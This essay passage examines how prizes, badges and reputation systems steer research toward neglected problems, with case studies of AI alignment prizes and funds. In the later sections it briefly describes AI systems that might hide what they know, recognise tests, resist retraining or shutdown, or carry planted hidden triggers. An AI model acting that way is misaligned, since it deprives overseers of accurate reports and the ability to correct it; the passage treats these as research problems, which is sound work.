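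Competition reduced the harm. When only three players could choose a mountain before it stopped paying, news of a ruby no longer lowered earnings, although groups still explored less. When only one player could choose each mountain, the news had no significant effect. This supports the claim that the priority rule can spread researchers out. It also fits the earlier example of ten researchers, who all chose the easier problem once they lost little by coming second.

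Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982 scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. They concentrated on that gene for years and didn't identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

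In their main estimate, which covers several thousand diseases, Hoelzemann and colleagues find that diseases with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. A simpler comparison gives 11 points. To separate the effect of early leads from other differences between diseases, they used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes shared with laboratory mice because these are convenient to study. But their measure of a gene's value depends partly on how many publications support it, so a good gene that few people have studied could look like a poor one. Some diseases may also have no better gene to find, though among those for which scientists eventually found one, a moderately promising early lead was still associated with a longer wait.

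A safety technique that works fairly well could have the same effect on alignment research. Each researcher might sensibly build on it, even though the field would benefit if a few looked for something better. In the example, a grant of slightly more than 1 would persuade a player to explore, and the other four players would gain a total of 4. This assumes that everyone can recognise a diamond. If a philosopher found the right theory of value and nobody else could tell, the others would keep to their current approaches and the grant would achieve little.

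### Paying for questions

People sometimes avoid a problem because nobody has turned it into a question they can work on. In 2010 Harvard Catalyst, a research centre at Harvard Medical School, held a challenge that rewarded people for proposing questions about type 1 diabetes. Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani, who helped design the challenge, describe it in *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School* (2013). In academic medicine, the same team usually thinks of an idea, carries out the research and publishes the results. The centre separated these stages by inviting ideas from anyone, having them evaluated, and then encouraging experts from related fields to join research teams.

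They report in MIT Sloan Management Review that Harvard's president emailed more than 40,000 staff and students and the invitation eventually reached more than 250,000 people. The call, printed in the Harvard Gazette (2010), asked for "testable questions and ideas" and told entrants they did not need the expertise or laboratory to answer them. It also invited diabetes specialists to submit ideas they had not explored. The White House (2010) reported that the challenge had 12 winners, including a Harvard undergraduate.

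Guinan and colleagues conclude that the challenge produced proposals that an ordinary grant review might have missed, and that many researchers wanted to work across disciplines. They recommend using open calls alongside existing ways of funding research, not in place of them. But the challenge was a single programme and not a controlled experiment, so its results don't show how many of the same ideas an ordinary call would have attracted, or whether the winning questions were better than those specialists were already asking.

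A study by Jeppesen and Lakhani, cited by Boudreau and colleagues, also suggests that outsiders can do well in contests. It found that people on InnoCentive, the contest platform that Harvard used, were more likely to solve problems further from their own field. This is compatible with the penalty that researchers face when they change subject, because contestants can choose problems where their knowledge happens to help, while a researcher who moves to a new field has to keep producing good work after using up their first idea.

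A similar challenge could suit neglected alignment problems. A philosopher could submit a question that points out a hidden assumption in an alignment scheme without learning to train a model, and would spend days on it instead of years. If the question helped company leaders understand a problem they had overlooked, it would also make an illegible problem legible, as Dai recommends. Judges would not have to know the right answer, but they would still have to decide which questions mattered. That was easier at Harvard, because everyone agreed that diabetes was important and the call was for questions that scientists could test.

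### From a weekend to a career

The TopCoder contests lasted 75 minutes, the software contest a weekend and the laboratory sessions about an hour. Each ended with a score or a ranking that participants could not easily dispute. The Harvard challenge asked for ideas and left the research for later. Nobody had to give up a job, an established reputation or several years of publications to take part.

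A participant who tried the school location lost a few rounds of profit, while an alignment researcher who moves into metaethics may spend years without a result. Even the successful Howard Hughes scientists took four or five years to pull ahead. Participants also knew that the experimenters would keep their promises, whereas a researcher has to trust that a funder will still exist, and still care about the same problem, several years later. The experimenters had also built a better option into the game, but nobody knows whether years of work on metaethics would lead to one.

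These differences matter less to a funder planning a short contest. The experiments suggest letting many people enter if the approach is uncertain, and considering a single large prize if novelty matters more than attracting entrants. A funder could test the second suggestion by randomly splitting potential entrants into two groups and, before anyone registers, announcing a single prize to one group and several prizes to the other. This would show who enters as well as what they produce. Testing whether a reward can redirect careers would take much longer, because the funder would have to assign multi-year grants at random among suitable applicants and see what they were working on after the money ran out.

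## Evidence on badges, honours and online reputation

TopCoder's programmers competed for public ratings even without a cash prize. Those ratings form a reputation system, which needs a visible score or mark, a rule for earning it, and an audience that cares. Major scientific prizes honour a few people for large achievements, but a website or journal can give marks to thousands of people for small steps. Rewarding small steps could suit a problem that nobody expects to solve soon.

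### How badges steer effort

On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, users earn badges for actions such as voting on a certain number of posts. The badges appear beside their names wherever they post. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) modelled how such badges change what people do.

In the model, each user has a preferred mix of activities, including everything they do away from the site. They can choose a different mix to reach a badge sooner, but this has a cost. At each step, the user tries to maximise

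(value of badges already won) + *θ* × (expected value of the next step) − *g*,

where *θ* is the chance that the user stays on the site for another step. The cost *g* grows with the square of the distance between the chosen mix and the preferred one.

Suppose a user normally spends 10% of steps on the rewarded activity, has a 1% chance of leaving for good after each step, and values the badge at 10. Raising the 10% by *d* lowers the user's payoff by 2*d*². The user does best by spending about 15% of steps on the activity when 20 actions away from the badge, 19% when ten away, and 24% when one away. Effort rises because a user close to the badge is less likely to leave before winning it. After winning, the user has no reason to do more than the usual 10%.

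Anderson and colleagues studied two Stack Overflow badges for voting, using the site's complete activity records from July 2008 to the end of 2010, which Stack Overflow gave them. One badge, Electorate, required 600 votes on questions. Users who won a badge voted much more as they approached it, then almost immediately returned to near their earlier level. Those close to the Electorate badge also cast fewer votes on answers, which did not count toward the 600. Their votes on questions were more favourable before they won than afterwards, so pursuing the badge may have made them less discriminating.

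In the model, a badge often works best when it is surprisingly hard to earn. In one example, the best threshold was 75 actions for a user who would otherwise have taken five. Two badges have more effect when their thresholds are far apart and they are equally valuable. These badges reward the number of actions, so the results are weak support for setting several demanding milestones on a neglected research problem. A badge for writing ten essays on metaethics would mostly produce more essays rather than progress on metaethics.

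### How many people respond

Anderson and colleagues looked at averages, which can hide large differences between people. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, followed 6,916 people who won the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019. They estimated that about 21% responded strongly to the badge, 42% did not respond, and the rest fell in between. The strong responders almost stopped voting once they had won it.

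Hoernle and colleagues also found that some of the apparent response is a statistical illusion. People are more likely to cross a threshold on a busy day. If someone's daily votes have an average of *m* and a variance of *v*, their expected number on the day they win a distant badge is close to

*m* + *v*/*m*,

even if they don't know the badge exists. For example, someone who casts ten votes on half of all days and none on the others has an average of 5 and a variance of 25. They can only win on a day when they vote, so their expected number that day is 10. An analyst who lined up many such people by the day they won would see voting double and then fall back. The illusion affects only a day or so, however, and cannot explain a longer rise.

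In a survey of 70 Stack Overflow users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, while 50% wanted to raise their reputation score and 87% wanted to learn. People may be reluctant to admit that they want badges, but the 24% figure is close to the estimate from the voting records.

Winners of the Electorate badge were only 0.18% of the site's voters but cast 38% of the votes, so a minority can still matter. For a neglected problem, the greater worry is that people will stop working on it once they get the badge.

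### An award that newcomers did not expect

People may respond differently to an honour they are not trying to win. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) tested this on the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing many new editors. Gallus and experienced editors created an award, "Edelweiss with Star". Each month, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and other unsuitable accounts, which left about 370 newcomers, and chose 150 of them at random.

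The winners received a message and a picture of the award on their public discussion page, and their names appeared on a list of winners. They got no money, and the award did little for their careers because most used pseudonyms. The other newcomers probably never knew the award existed.

The experiment covered 1,617 winners and 2,390 other newcomers over 11 months. In the month after the award, 42% of the winners made at least one edit, compared with 35% of the others. The difference was smaller for edits to articles (36% against 32%). Winners remained more active for a year, although the gap shrank to three percentage points by the second quarter and was no longer statistically significant in the fifth. Some winners received higher awards during the first six months, which may have helped keep them active.

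Only about 6% of winners displayed the award on their profile page, so showing off was probably not the main motive. Some wrote that they were glad someone had noticed their work. One had planned to make only occasional corrections but was now writing their first article.

Gallus warns against relying too much on one surprising experiment, and calculates that it should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of such an effect from 1% to about 17%, or from 20% to 83%.

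In the earlier example of 50 newcomers to a hard problem, an award with the same proportional effect as Gallus's would leave about three people instead of two after two funding rounds. That is a good result for an award that was only a picture of a flower, but a more patient funder could achieve much more. Unlike a volunteer, who can make another edit in a few minutes, a researcher without funding may have to take another job.

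### Badges for sharing data

In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began putting a badge on articles whose authors had made their data public. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, compared its articles with those in four psychology journals that had no badges. The share of *Psychological Science* articles reporting open data rose from 2.5% in the two years before badges to 22.8% afterwards, and reached 39.4% in the first half of 2015. At the other journals it fell from 3.3% to 2.1%.

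Claims of open data were also more reliable in articles with badges. Readers could obtain data for all 46 articles with an open-data badge, and the data were complete for 38. In the journals without badges, 37 articles listed a website or repository where readers could find the data. Kidwell and colleagues could obtain the data for only 15 of these, and six had complete data.

A randomised trial found no such benefit. In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) emailed authors whose papers were under review at a medical journal. They offered a randomly chosen half a badge for sharing data and only told the others about data sharing. Authors shared data for two of the 57 papers in the badge group and two of the 54 in the other group.

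Random assignment usually gives better evidence than comparing a journal before and after a change. *Psychological Science* made other changes in 2014, so the before-and-after study may have attributed their effects to badges. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2018) cites a critic, Hilda Bastian, who counted four of them. The comparison journals help to rule out a trend across psychology, but not the effects of changes at *Psychological Science* alone. Authors who already shared data might also have switched to that journal, although Kidwell and colleagues think too few did so to explain such a rapid rise in sharing.

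The trial also tested a weaker version of the badge. *Psychological Science* displayed badges on articles and its website and mentioned them in weekly emails, while authors at *BMJ Open* received a single email. Brian Nosek, one of Kidwell's co-authors, told the trial's investigators that badges needed a stronger signal from the journal. If badges work by changing what colleagues expect of one another, a private offer to some of a journal's authors will miss most of the effect, because few colleagues will know about the badge.

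The fields also differ. Medical researchers often have to protect patients' privacy, and psychologists were already under pressure to make their work easier to check.

Finally, the trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest effect. The investigators wanted 171 papers in each group but recruited only 80, and some of those dropped out before the analysis. A large effect would have been harder to miss, since raising the sharing rate to 20% would have meant shared data for about 11 of the 57 papers. The trial is good evidence that an emailed offer does little to make medical authors share data, but it does not show that the badges at *Psychological Science* failed. A better test would introduce badges at randomly chosen journals.

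Even a successful badge may reward only what is easy to check. The *BMJ Open* investigators needed an average of three minutes to confirm that a dataset was available, but checking the research itself takes much longer. The review *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 *Psychological Science* articles with open-data badges. The researchers succeeded with nine articles on their own and six more with the authors' help. In metaethics, a badge could encourage authors to state their assumptions or answer published objections, but it could not certify that they were right.

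### Accepting a study before the results exist

A registered report goes further than a badge because it changes when a journal decides what to publish. Researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers carry it out properly. Researchers can therefore get credit for a good test of an idea that turns out to be wrong.

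*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. This suggests that many of the negative results in registered reports would otherwise have gone unpublished. But researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for ideas they doubted. Many of the registered reports were also replications, so the gap does not measure the effect of the format alone.

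Registered reports remove one reason for caution, since a negative result would no longer prevent publication. But they may add another, because an unpopular idea could be rejected at the planning stage, as in Gross and Bergstrom's model of grant review.

The format suits experiments on AI models, where a researcher can describe a test in advance. It is harder to use in metaethics, because writing a detailed plan for an argument requires working out most of the argument.

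### Karma and the annual review

The essays by Dai and Wentworth discussed earlier appeared on LessWrong, a website where many alignment researchers share their work. Its companion site, the Alignment Forum, is for alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. A post's karma is the total of readers' up and down votes. Authors accumulate karma from these votes, and users with more karma can cast stronger votes.

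Karma gives authors credit within hours, but posts with high karma stay prominent for longer and attract more readers, which can raise their karma further. The writer Gwern informally tested whether the first comment on a post also influenced its karma. The effect looked fairly large, but the data did not fit the assumptions of the statistical test, so the result is inconclusive.

Every winter, LessWrong users reconsider posts that are one to two years old, a process the site describes as something like its own peer review. A post needs two preliminary votes to enter the discussion and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Of 5,330 posts from 2022, 579 received a nomination and 168 reached the final vote, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. Voters could rate a post as good (1 point), important (4 points) or extremely important (9 points).

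A post on an obscure problem needs only a few supporters to reach the final vote, but it needs many more to do well there. If three readers rate it extremely important, it gets 27 points, while a post that 40 readers consider good gets 40. The organisers also give more weight to voters with more karma, so the result depends partly on who supports a post.

Philosophical writing can succeed under these rules. In the latest review, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, took first place and had six posts in the top 50, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. But Carlsmith was already well known, so his result is weak evidence of how voters would treat an unfamiliar author.

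### Whether later votes agree with first reactions

The evidence on this is thin. In *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a discussion of the first review, a user reported a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its score in the later vote, or 0.425 with one unusual post left out. On these figures, karma accounts for only 13–18% of the variation in later scores.

Agreement across the whole site might be stronger or weaker than this. The calculation covered only about 75 posts that had passed the earlier stages. If most of these already had high karma, leaving out the others probably lowered the correlation. But some of the same people voted both times, and they were more likely to have read popular posts, which may have raised it. Above about 150 karma, extra karma seemed to be only weakly related to the later score, which one commenter took as weak evidence that popular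 posts attract votes because they are popular.

The later vote has its own biases. The unusual post, *Affordance Widths*, scored −140, and a member of the LessWrong team thought this was because voters did not want its author in a book of the year's best posts. The same person worried that the vote had ranked posts by prestige as well as by truth and usefulness. The ranking also depended on who voted. The technical post *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?* ranked in the top ten among Alignment Forum users but lower among voters as a whole.

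Figures from the Effective Altruism Forum, which has a similar karma system, are no more conclusive. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* reports a correlation of 0.4 between karma and estimates of impact, but it covers only eight posts, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. The essay also cites a correlation of 0.47 between karma and the results of a vote on the best posts of the forum's first decade.

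Most of these comparisons are between one vote and another, so they cannot show whether early or late voters were better judges. There seems to be no good study of whether either kind of vote identifies correct work. LessWrong could at least measure the effect of prestige by hiding authors' names and karma from a random half of its review voters.

When a LessWrong post reaches 100 karma, a program also opens a betting market, played for points, on whether the post will make the top 50 in the site's annual review. According to *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents*, each market starts at 14%. An author could get some credit before the review if bettors expected the post to do well. But bettors try to predict what voters will like, and a post about an illegible problem may never reach 100 karma.

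Waiting a year or two helps only if critics find the flaws in that time, and in metaethics they may not. The organisers give critics a small incentive to look. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* records prizes of $50 to $200 for 31 of the 227 written reviews. These prizes reward checking other people's work, which earns little credit under the priority rule.

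## The record of prizes for technical alignment research

LessWrong pays its reviewers small sums, but other organisers have offered alignment researchers prizes of up to $100,000. None of them ran a controlled experiment, but several organisers, winners and disappointed entrants publicly explained their decisions, which gives some evidence of whether a prize led anyone to do work they would not otherwise have done.

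### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize from November 2017 to the end of 2018, with money from Paul Christiano. People could enter any technical, philosophical or strategic work on alignment that they had posted publicly during the round, and the organisers chose what they thought was best. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, reported far more entries than they had hoped for, and tripled the planned prize money of $5,000.

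| Round ended | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The total was $60,000, although people sometimes quote $50,000. Part of the fall in entries may come from a change in counting. The figure of 12 is for participants, some of whom submitted several pieces, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) then limited everyone to one entry. They also extended the last round to five and a half months in case people needed more time, but entries did not recover.

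The organisers blamed the decline on the end of the novelty and a lack of prestige. Worse odds cannot explain it, because the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. One organiser thought that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that a much larger sum would mostly attract bad entries. This organiser thought prestige was a stronger motive, but that it would shrink as fewer people entered, which would put off still more. The prize did carry a little prestige. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced on its website that a former intern, Alex Turner, had won (CHAI (2019)).

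Two winners said the prize had changed what they wrote. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which classifies the ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it, had been in a drafts folder for months, one-fifth written. Garrabrant doubted it would have been finished without the prize, and said that finishing it had led to other public writing. Vanessa Kosoy, who had been reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, said much the same about an essay setting out a research agenda. Both already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so the prize changed what they published more than what they worked on.

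The announcements list eight of the eleven winning entries in the first two rounds under research organisations. After the last round, a commenter could find no winner in any round with a full-time project outside alignment. Turner replied that he had been one, researching molecule design and thinking about alignment for perhaps five to ten hours a week. But he had developed the idea for an internship application and extended it as a project for a statistics course, so the prize probably rewarded work he was already doing and didn't recruit him to the field.

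At least one reader started work because of the prize. This person said the money was not the reason, and guessed that the prize had showed that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs. But another lost interest on seeing that the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work regardless, and one entrant felt discouraged by how polished the winning entries were. Slepnev and Mowshowitz ended the prize after four rounds, and one organiser concluded that beginners need gradual rewards, such as a subsidy for studying or mentoring, more than a high-stakes contest.

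### Whether a prize should demand a difference

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the top award in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize for a 67-page paper they had started well before the round opened. In a comment on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (2018), a reader asked what the point was of paying for work that would have appeared anyway.

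The prize's funder replied that restricting awards to work that wouldn't have happened without the prize would save some money but work against the long-term goal of a world where people who do good alignment research have plenty of money. The funder added that it would also give every winner a reason to exaggerate the prize's influence on their work. Another commenter said that if a prize is meant to raise the standing of useful work, the winner's motives don't matter, as long as people trust the judges to reward usefulness.

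This is a good defence of how to choose winners, but it makes the prize's success harder to measure. Paying established researchers can persuade others that good work will earn money in future only if those others believe the prize will continue. A commenter argued for promising several years of prizes in advance, because a strong newcomer might need more than a year to learn enough to compete. The organisers ended the prize after fourteen months, and one person who had been preparing an entry for the next round could not submit it.

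Others built on some of the winning work. David Manheim worked with Garrabrant to turn the taxonomy into a paper, then extended it to cases where people deliberately exploit a measure. The judges also rewarded philosophical work. Stuart Armstrong won $3,000 for essays on how to resolve contradictions in human values. Dai, whose essays on illegible problems appeared seven years later, received $2,500 in the final round for two pieces, one of them on neglected problems. Both had already written about these subjects for years, so their awards are not evidence that a prize can draw people to neglected subjects.

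### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group Christiano founded, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Wentworth's Alice gave up on. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the AI may know what happened even though the footage looks normal. Researchers want to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions about what the AI knows.

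Researchers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. A reporter that passes on what the AI knows will get all of these right, and so will one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when something has fooled people, which is when people need the truth. Good training scores therefore do not show which kind of reporter the researchers have built.

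Entrants proposed ways to train the honest reporter, and the Center looked for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the method would produce the other reporter instead. This let the judges assess proposals without knowing the solution. The advertised prizes ran from $5,000 to $50,000, and a proposal could win even if the judges found a counterexample. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Center received 30 proposals from 25 people by mid-January and gave a total of $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals, picked 32 winners and paid out $274,000.

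That is about $1,400 per proposal, less than the $2,000 per entry in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, which drew only ten entries. Several things could explain the difference. The field had grown in three years, the top prize was much larger, and entrants had a specific puzzle to work on instead of an open call for good work. Someone with a new idea could also enter after a few days' thought.

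The contest therefore shows that a hard conceptual problem can attract many people, although thinking about a problem for a few days is a much smaller commitment than changing careers. The Center later described the prize as more pedagogical than its newer contest.

### Finding tasks where larger models do worse

The 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, models had to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. The organisers could run each task on models of several sizes and plot the results, but a panel still had to judge which tasks mattered.

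The organisers advertised $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but awarded only eleven of the smallest prizes, at $5,000 each, for a total of $55,000. Researchers who later tested a larger model found that on six of the eleven tasks, performance got worse as models grew and then improved again. The original measurements were correct, but they were a poor guide to the more important question of how larger models would perform.

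### Judges whom outsiders do not recognise

Late in 2022, AI Alignment Awards announced two contests on central problems in alignment. One was about goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an AI learns a goal that works in training but fails in other situations. For example, an AI trained on a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to move right rather than to get the coin. The other was about corrigibility, particularly how to build an AI that does not resist being shut down. Entrants needed no experience in AI safety. Prizes could reach $100,000, though the organisers said most would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

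Under the early rules, about ten students would grade short essays without seeing the authors' names and pass the best to senior researchers. An experienced corrigibility researcher welcomed attention to a problem that almost nobody worked on, but found it strange to expect progress from 500-word essays graded by students. The organisers replied that the essay was often only a first step, to be followed by feedback and further work.

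The sharper complaint was about the four senior judges, Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. A machine-learning researcher who respected them counted only one first-author paper at a leading conference among them. The researcher expected more than 60% of colleagues in their lab to react badly, for instance by concluding that rich people with no knowledge of machine learning were behind the whole effort. A second researcher, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel of insiders would look suspicious even if the judging was fair. That prize had some of the same problems, but it had a more precise scoring system, a more varied panel and outside reviewers.

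The organisers answered that they had chosen judges from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that established researchers were not their main audience. They also thought that nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to score answers precisely. Each side had a point, because an unknown expert may be the best person to recognise a correct answer, but the winner will get little credit from people who have never heard of that expert. At the agricultural shows, manufacturers valued a medal because farmers trusted the judges.

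The contests drew 118 submissions. AI Alignment Awards gave $1,000 to each of five and between $5,000 and $16,000 to each of seven others, so nobody came close to the advertised maximum. The number of submissions does not settle the argument about the judges, because there is no record of the established researchers who chose not to enter. The 60% figure was also a guess, which a survey of a few laboratories could have tested cheaply before the launch.

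### Turning a theory into a score

The Alignment Research Center took a different approach in June 2026. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, invited people to improve on the Center's own algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes after a warm-up round. The task uses small neural networks with random weights. Each layer turns the numbers *h*ₖ₋₁ from the layer before into

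*h*ₖ = max(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁, 0),

where *W*ₖ is a grid of random weights and max replaces negative numbers with zero. The first version has eight layers of 256 numbers each. Contestants write a program that reads the weights and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The most accurate program wins, within a limit on computation.

The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and take the average, but a formula can sometimes do better. If a single unit has a weight of 1 and its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging over 100 random inputs typically misses this by about 0.06, and averaging over 10,000 by about 0.006. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers no longer follow such a simple distribution, so the calculation needs approximations. The Center's methods beat sampling in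 wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

The purpose is to find out whether a highly intelligent AI would ever undermine human control. Testing it on many inputs may not reveal this, since the AI might recognise the tests. The Center hopes to develop methods for answering such questions from the weights instead, starting with random networks and then adapting the methods to each step of training.

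In this contest, a stranger gets the same score as an expert for an equally good program, which removes the doubt over whether judges will recognise a good entry. But the contest is much narrower than the problem it serves. An excellent program for random networks may be useless for trained ones, and contestants have no reason to care. The Center offers a separate prize for its favourite idea described in a technical report, which gives people some reason to explain a method as well as tune it. Hilton and colleagues warn that the tool for counting computation is easy to cheat.

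Contestants may use AI as much as they like, and the Center wants to see how far AI can get on a problem with a well-defined score. Attracting people therefore matters less for this prize than for one on a problem without a score, which still depends on people choosing to think about the problem. If a contestant's AI agents find a better algorithm over a weekend, the Center has what it wanted even if nobody has moved into alignment research.

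### Rewarding corrigibility research after the fact

Retroactive funding pays for work already judged valuable, in the hope that others will expect similar payment. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, manages such a fund for corrigibility. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for that year from the donor Peter McCluskey, about half of it in prizes. Harms thinks very few people work directly on corrigibility, and favours it partly because ethics is so far from solved that nobody would know which values to give an AI.

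Retrospective prizes need no application. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) argues that they pay only for work that exists, bring attention to good ideas and sometimes buy more effort per dollar than grants do. The fund gave six researchers $27,000 in July. Harms added $48,000 at the end of September, bringing the total to about two dozen winners in roughly a dozen teams, and planned to award more than $60,000 in another round in December 2026.

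Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto received $14,000, the largest award for work that Harms described as the clearest advance. An AI that has partly learned a goal has a reason to resist further training, since the training might change the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to convert a goal into one that gives the AI no such reason. Roughly, the AI chooses actions by predicting the reward they would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by preventing them. Harms also featured *Agents Gone ROGUE*, a Carnegie Mellon University test of whether AI agents accept correction while doing ordinary computer tasks.

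The prize cannot have prompted Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, which is dated October 2025, months before the fund existed. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2026, so Hudson could also get ordinary academic credit for it. An award like this can draw people to corrigibility only by changing what they expect to happen next.

How much the prizes motivate researchers depends on whether they trust the fund to last. Suppose a researcher thinks the fund has an even chance of existing next year, and that a good paper would then have a one-in-five chance of winning $14,000. The prospect is worth $1,400 on average, or $2,800 if the fund were certain to exist. Harms hopes to make the prizes "regular, predictable, and large", but calls the first awards ad hoc and says nobody has guaranteed the fund's future. The announcement had also limited the prizes to work done in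 2026. Relaxing this rule was generous to Hudson, but it makes the next round harder to predict.

To avoid paying people who needed no encouragement, Harms also excluded seven major contributors to the subject, including Christiano, Wentworth and Dai, in favour of people who had not yet "made it". The money is more likely to affect these people's careers. The drawback is that ambitious newcomers can see that the best-known work in the field went unrewarded. In the discussion of *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, a critic argued that a corrigible AI could help a few people seize power, so public work on corrigibility does harm. Harms replied that good arguments of this kind could win prizes too, and had already set aside money for one of corrigibility's critics.

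### What the same fund's grants did

The fund's grants are a useful comparison with the prizes because the same person chose the recipients of both. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* records more than 100 applications, which asked for about $2.5 million in total. Eight applicants received a total of $132,000. They included the founder of a robotics company who was changing careers, a physician who had worked in palliative care, a recent philosophy graduate in Beijing, and an undergraduate who had already spent the summer writing about the theory. Hudson received another $20,000 towards a new research group.

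These are much clearer cases of people taking up a neglected problem than any from the prizes, though some of these people might have done so without the money. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms writes that redirecting someone who would have worked on making AI more capable is worth far more than the project the grant pays for. But Harms also thinks that few people change path easily, that those who do tend to move on later, and that the ideal applicant is an outsider who was interested in corrigibility before the fund existed. Such a person is a less risky choice for a grant, but is also more likely to have worked on corrigibility without one. A fund could learn more by checking in two years what its grantees and the strongest rejected applicants are working on.

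Hardly anyone proposed philosophical work, although Harms considers it one of the most valuable things an individual could do. This may be partly because the fund asked in its terms for work relevant to people who build real systems and warned against theory that was too esoteric. Philosophers may also not have heard of the fund. Money for a neglected subject went mostly to areas where applicants could promise an experiment or software.

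### A prize of tens of millions of dollars

All these prizes were small compared with a salary at an AI company, and some people have proposed a far larger prize. In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spent about 16 hours investigating a prize of tens of millions of dollars or more. The funder Holden Karnofsky had tentatively discussed spending around $1 billion.

The investigation estimated that people had by then spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety, and that the Millennium Prizes had attracted 7 million hours of mathematics. An alignment prize one-fortieth as attractive would bring in 175,000 hours. That comes to $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize, or $570 an hour if $100 million would attract the same people. The investigation gave a 5% chance to an optimistic case in which the prize would be a quarter as attractive as the Millennium Prizes and cost a tenth as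 much per hour.

These figures include all the time that mathematicians spent on the Millennium Prize problems, even though most of the problems were famous long before anyone offered money. If mathematicians would have spent nine-tenths of those hours anyway, each extra hour from a $100 million prize costs $5,700 instead of $570. But the sponsor pays only if somebody wins, so a one-in-ten chance of that brings the expected cost back to $570. According to the investigation, the comparison is doubtful because the Millennium Prizes have a standing among mathematicians that a new alignment prize would lack.

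The strongest argument for a huge prize is that it might interest brilliant people who have never considered alignment. But a colleague of the investigator suspected that people who could be moved by money might not be the best researchers, since an established computer scientist already earns well and would give up a lot by changing subject. A prize that attracted only existing alignment researchers would just move them from one problem to another. Very high salaries might work better because they pay for full-time work, while a prize may prompt only ten hours of work out of curiosity. Several $10 million prizes, including one aimed at philosophers, could reach more kinds of people than a single $100 million prize.

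However, nobody had a question worth the money. Rethink Priorities thought that outsiders would not devote years to a contest decided by whether five alignment researchers liked the answer. It recommended finding a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept and whose solution would be easy to recognize, and advised against an enormous prize for philosophy or theory.

Delaney similarly argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner but anyone can check the answer, such as building hardware that verifies what a data centre is computing. An existing example is a $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger that the organisers had planted in an AI model. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment this precisely. A sponsor could offer billions and let a varied panel of safety researchers decide whether alignment was solved,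 but Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps and would rather reward those. Smaller, open-ended prizes continue, such as Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, which offers $20,000 for the best work on how AI systems should treat one another.

Delaney sees one advantage in paying late: a donor whose investments are growing quickly could pay more than twice what a grant would provide now, and could use better AI to help judge the work. A reader pointed out that the larger sum helps only if the donor's money grows faster than the researcher's would. If both can double their money in a year, a researcher should value $2 million next year no more than $1 million today.

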